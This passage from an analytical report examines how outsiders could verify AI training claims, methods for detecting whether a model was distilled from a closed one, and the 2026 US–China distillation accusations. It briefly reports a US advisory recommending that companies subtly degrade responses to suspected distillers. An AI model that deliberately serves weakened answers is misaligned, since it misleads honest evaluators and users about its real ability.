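| Training sessions | Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (bug fixing) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
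| R2E-Gym (bug fixing) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (bug fixing) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym (other coding tasks) | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on two of the three bug-fixing sets made the model worse at writing tests. Hybrid-Gym improved all three scores, although it contains none of the three kinds of work tested. Its tasks include finding a function in a large project and tracing which other functions it uses. If a developer reported only SWE-bench Verified, SWE-smith would look best, but a buyer who also needs tests written would do better with Hybrid-Gym.

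Training on the same software projects that SWE-bench uses gave no extra benefit. This is mild evidence against the worry that familiarity with those projects inflates scores, but the experiment used only 500 sessions and an easy subset of the benchmark.

Small formatting details can matter more than the teacher's ability. OpenAI's o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, and student models trained on its sessions stopped calling tools. After Xie and colleagues merged those turns, the same sessions worked well for training.

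Agent skills learned through on-policy distillation can also transfer to new tasks. In *ActionOPD* (2026), student models gained an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points across four agent benchmarks not used in their training. If a developer publishes both the student and the model it started from, a tester can similarly compare them on new tasks, including kinds of work that the launch post does not mention.

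### Records that would make training claims checkable

Outsiders would need several records to verify how a model was made and what it cost:

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Dated training logs, with tokens processed, chips in use and restarts | Chip-hours, token count and interruptions in the main run |
| Checkpoints saved during training, with the code and settings | Whether the stated data and method really lead from one checkpoint to the next |
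| Lists of training data, including text from other models | Contamination, and the number of tokens each teacher supplied |
| A list of earlier and failed runs | How much research the published cost leaves out |
| Chip invoices or rental contracts | Whether the assumed hourly price is realistic |

Checkpoints are the strongest evidence because they would be hard for a developer to fake. An outsider could load one, continue training on the listed data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of V3's pretraining would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Rounding differences would keep the weights from matching exactly, but the model's prediction errors should fall at a similar rate.

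Fully open models show that developers can publish much of this. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can search the data for benchmark questions or repeat part of the training. Tang and Yang used an OLMo model as one of their student models, but they still created artificial facts because the training data of language models is too vast to audit for everything a model already knows.

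If part of a fully open model's training data came from a closed teacher model's API, the student's developer can publish the prompts, the answers and the API bill, but only the teacher's developer knows how much computing went into the teacher.

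## Testing whether a model was distilled from a closed one

Few developers publish such records, so outsiders usually have to rely on weaker evidence. They also need to separate three questions, because good evidence on one may be no help in answering the others: whether a company collected a closed model's answers, whether it trained its own model on them, and how much that training improved the model's abilities.

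| Evidence, strongest first | Who can inspect it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own disclosure | Anyone, if it appears in a paper or model card | Collection and training, for the models it names |
| The teacher company's account logs | The company, its cloud hosts and any investigators they admit | Collection, and sometimes who was behind it |
| Statistical traces in the student | Mostly people who can run the student's weights | That the student probably trained on the teacher's text, from whatever source |
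| Similar style, or use of the teacher's name | Anyone who can chat with the model | Very little on its own |

The first evidence to check is the developer's own disclosure, because developers have little reason to falsely report training on a closed model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese researchers have trained models on American models' outputs, but not that Moonshot did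 so for Kimi K3.

### Names and writing style

A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, though people often treat it as proof. Text written by AI models is common on the web, including conversations that ChatGPT users have posted. A developer that trains on such pages can end up with a model that sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, even if the developer never used OpenAI's API.

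A model can also pick up another model's name from the harness it runs in. Claude Code's instructions include the statement that the model is Claude Code, so a different model running in that harness may repeat this. A tester should therefore ask the model its name without any system prompt, many times and in several languages. A model that gives the right name may still have been distilled, since a developer can remove rivals' names from its training data with a text search.

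*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looks for contradictions in what a model says about its identity and measures how similar its answers are to other models' answers. By these measures, most well-known models are highly distilled, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Base models, which have had only general training, score higher than the finished versions. This would make sense if the measures partly detect training on AI text from the web, and developers later hide the effects by teaching the model its own name.

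Similar answers are not much better as evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several similarity measures in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, using 19 small student models whose teachers they knew because they had trained the students themselves. With four candidate teachers, counting shared word sequences identified the right one for 47% of the students, and comparing the meaning of answers did so for 42%. Random guessing would get 25%, and naming Llama every time would get 37%. Counting shared sequences identified the teacher of all seven Llama students but of none of the six students of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model.

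Another option is a classifier, a program trained to recognise which model wrote a text. A classifier can show that a student model writes like Claude, but not whether the student learned this from Claude's API, from web pages or from a third model that both resemble. It also has to choose among the models it was trained to recognise.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues get much better results by comparing the student with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student that never saw the teacher's text. The tester sends the same prompts to every candidate teacher and saves the answers. The tester then runs the student and the reference model on those answers and records each model's average loss per token, which is lower when the model assigns the tokens higher probability.

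**Score = reference model's loss on the teacher's answers − student's loss on the same answers**

Suppose the reference model's loss on Claude's answers is 0.90 and the student's is 0.70, for a score of 0.20. If the losses on Gemini's answers are 0.85 and 0.80, the score is 0.05, so Claude is the more likely teacher. The subtraction is necessary because some models write text that any other model can easily predict. Using the student's loss alone, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher only 11% of the time.

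The score requires token probabilities from the student and the reference model, which anyone can get from open weights. It requires only text from the teacher, so the teacher can be a closed model.

With the subtraction, the method identified the teacher for all 19 students. It also picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidate teachers for seven publicly released models trained on R1's answers. As few as 32 training examples left a detectable trace. When the teacher had answered under unusual instructions that the tester didn't know, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students, or three of four after the tester added samples of the student's own writing.

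In a real dispute, the true teacher may not be on the list at all, and one candidate always comes first. Rawat and colleagues therefore also require the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a certain margin. They tried to set the margin so that it would still work on students and teachers they had not used to set it:

| How they set the margin | Correct decisions | Students detected | Wrong teacher named when the right one was off the list |
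|---|---|---|---|
| With other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (83%) | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Without any student of the teacher in question | 46 of 76 (61%) | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| With other students of R1, for the seven released models | 26 of 28 (93%) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so 61% accuracy is poor. The test detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of Llama's seven students.

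Many closed models show customers only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, which is a serious problem for testing whether another model was distilled from them. When Rawat and colleagues gave their method R1's final answers without the reasoning, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. A test of whether Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude could easily fail in the same way, and might identify the wrong model as the teacher.

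The choice of reference model matters just as much. For students of GPT-OSS-120B, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with a base model from the same family cut accuracy from 100% to zero. Three cases without a known answer show how much confidence the reference allows:

- For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the reference was QwQ-32B-Preview, released four months earlier. R1 came out between the two and ranked far ahead of the other candidates. This is the most credible of the three findings.
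- For DeepSeek R1, the reference was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top.
- For GPT-OSS, there was no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. Taken at face value, that would make OpenAI's model a student of Chinese ones, but Rawat and colleagues call the result highly uncertain.

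They also found that o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models do, and that their students inherit this tendency. Replacing those characters with plain codes raised the loss of four known o1 students by 0.06 to 0.07, and that of R1 by 0.94, at least 12 times as much. But each known student was compared with its own pre-distillation version, while R1 was compared with a model that differs from it in many other ways, so the larger increase probably doesn't mean that R1 learned 12 times as much from o1. The tiny p-value for R1 rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out these other differences.

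One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

### Watermarks and other tests

A company can make its model's text traceable with a watermark. At each position, a hidden rule uses the previous few tokens to choose which tokens the serving software will slightly favour. Readers don't notice the change, but a model trained on enough of this text learns the same preferences.

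*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for these preferences that doesn't need the student's weights. The experiments used 50 students of each of 24 designs, with up to 8.2 billion parameters. With the false-positive rate set to at most 1 in 1,000, the test detected 45% of students in one setting, compared with 1.3% for an older test. With the rate set to at most 1 in 20, it detected 96% to 100% of the students for each of four teachers.

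The teacher's company must have added the watermark before anyone collected the text, so this method can't settle old disputes about unmarked models. Rawat and colleagues also cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove a watermark. Even a clear trace doesn't show how the developer got the text, which may have come from web pages.

Two other methods differ in the access they need. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains small mixture-of-experts models to imitate the suspected teacher and student, then compares which experts each imitation uses for subjects such as maths and code. This needs only text from both models, but an imitation's experts may not reflect how the original works. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. Rawat and colleagues describe it as a method for image models.

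### What a positive result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

**Odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if distilled / chance of the evidence if not)**

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a developer trained its model on Claude's answers, then finds that the model sometimes calls itself Claude. Assume that 40% of models trained on Claude's answers would do this, and that 25% of other models would too, because of web text or instructions. The finding multiplies the odds by 40/25, or 1.6, which raises the probability to only 41%.

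The same calculation works for the statistical tests:

| Evidence | Chance if distilled | Chance if not | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the teacher's name | 40% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) | 1.6 | 41% |
| Comparison with earlier version, unfamiliar teacher | 68% (13 of 19) | 26% (5 of 19) | 2.6 | 53% |
| Comparison with earlier version, familiar teacher | 68% (13 of 19) | At most 15% (0 of 19) | At least 4.7 | At least 67% |
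| Watermark at the 1-in-1,000 threshold | 45% | 0.1% | 450 | Over 99% |

The 15% is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, since 19 tests without a false alarm don't prove that the rate is zero. The false-alarm figures for the comparison test come from models distilled from a different teacher, so a model that never learned from any teacher might behave differently. If the teacher hides its reasoning, the detection rate may fall to the false-alarm rate, and a positive result would then be no evidence of distillation.

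The tester can't multiply the figures in the first two rows together, because AI-generated text from the web could cause both results. A negative result may also be weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled. At the strict threshold, the watermark test misses more than half of student models, so a model it doesn't flag still has a 19% chance of being one.

### Building controls

A tester who wants error rates for a particular accusation needs students with known histories. The tester would start from an earlier version of the suspect model and:

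1. train some copies on the suspected teacher's answers
2. train others on answers from different teachers
3. train others on ordinary web text that includes AI conversations
4. run the test on all the copies without knowing which is which, and set the threshold from the results

Rawat and colleagues did something close to the first two steps. Adding the copies trained on web text would be valuable, because such training is the most common innocent explanation.

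Each of their training runs needed only two Nvidia H200 chips, but their student models had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A tester could use smaller models, though the error rates might not apply to larger ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good candidate for such a test because Kimi K3 is public and would be a close reference. The test would then detect only what Moonshot added between the two releases. The tester may also need the teacher company's permission to train the control models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models.

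### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it traced them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers; accounts shared payment methods |
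| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

This is strong evidence of collection if the logs match Anthropic's description, but Anthropic didn't publish them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. It says other companies saw the same activity in some cases, which would make the attribution more reliable.

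The purpose of the exchanges can't be inferred from their number alone, because developers also run benchmarks on rivals' models. A leaderboard run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 involves 330 attempts. If each attempt takes 100 model calls, five runs would produce more exchanges than Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Reaching MiniMax's total would take almost 400 runs, so benchmarking doesn't plausibly explain it.

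The content of the requests is better evidence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training but has little use in a benchmark. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time its article came out.

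In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically, pointing out that Fable 5 became public only 15 days before Kimi K3 launched (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Outside experts objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody owns copyright in a model's output.

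Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Fable 5's answers, since pretraining a model that size in 15 days is not believable. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some of those answers in the last stage of training, and it doesn't address older Claude models.

On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, had hidden the traffic behind resellers, and had saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

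The advisory lists the models each company supposedly targeted, but not the logs behind the lists, and some details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but outsiders can't tell. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

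*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but the data may not have cost much. At an assumed $15 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of DeepSeek's figure.

The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. An honest evaluator who sends thousands of benchmark prompts from a new account might be mistaken for a distiller and then measure a deliberately weakened model.

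### The Chinese replies

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to ABC's request for comment. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the commerce ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatening countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. They also object that the advisory provided no evidence. That is a fair objection to the public document, although the agencies may have evidence they can't release.

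The commerce ministry had responded to the Kimi K3 accusation in July. In a note on its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Distillation may be widespread, but that doesn't support the denial. AsiaOne reports that in private talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, without making concrete commitments.

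CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry also claimed many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Outsiders could test this claim more easily than the American accusations, because many Chinese models are open-weight and show their full reasoning. The hard part would be getting token probabilities from a closed American student model.

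### How much ability did distillation add?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures, which covered seven Chinese labs by October, measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

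Training on Claude's answers would not produce DeepSeek V4 Pro's smaller cache or Kimi K3's linear attention. Both are features of the models' designs, which outsiders can check. The dispute is about how much distillation contributed to the models' ability, and the public evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of that.

The amount of text collected from a teacher model is a poor guide to how much a student model gains from it. Rawat and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 answers from different teachers. Its score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from 39.8% to 53.4% with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, but only to 42.6% with Llama. Distillation did not improve the student in five of the 24 combinations of student, teacher and prompts they tried. A thousand well-chosen answers can help more than many more poor ones, and a small model's gains may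 not predict those of a model that is already strong.

Trends after a company loses access to its teacher would be more informative. If distillation was the main cause of its progress, the company should slow down relative to similar companies that never had access:

**Effect = change in the accused company's rate of progress − change in the comparison company's rate of progress**

Chip controls make this hard to measure. In November 2026, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. A slowdown in 2027 could come from having fewer chips, losing access to American models, or both. The two causes are also connected if, as Anthropic argues, large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

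Comparing different skills within one company could help separate the effect of losing the teacher model from that of a chip shortage. According to Anthropic, the distillation campaigns mostly targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Suppose that, after access ends, a company's monthly gain falls from 50 rating points to 25 on agent tasks and from 30 to 20 on maths, so agent progress slows by 15 points a month more than maths progress. If the chip shortage affected both skills equally, the loss of the teacher could explain those 15 points. But agent training uses long sessions that take a lot of computing, so a chip shortage may hurt it more. A company with the same shortage but no history of distillation would be a useful check, though one may be hard to find.

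Access also rarely ends on a clear date. Anthropic says that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers can save useful answers and reuse them, and companies can switch to another teacher model. Continued progress after a ban therefore would not prove that distillation had been unimportant.

The developer could get a much clearer answer by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the closed model's answers and one on the same amount of other material, and comparing them on held-out tasks. Both runs should use the same number of chip-hours, so that the result doesn't depend on how many chips the company has. Moonshot could do this on a small model for far less than it spent on Kimi K3, and could let an outside evaluator choose the tasks.
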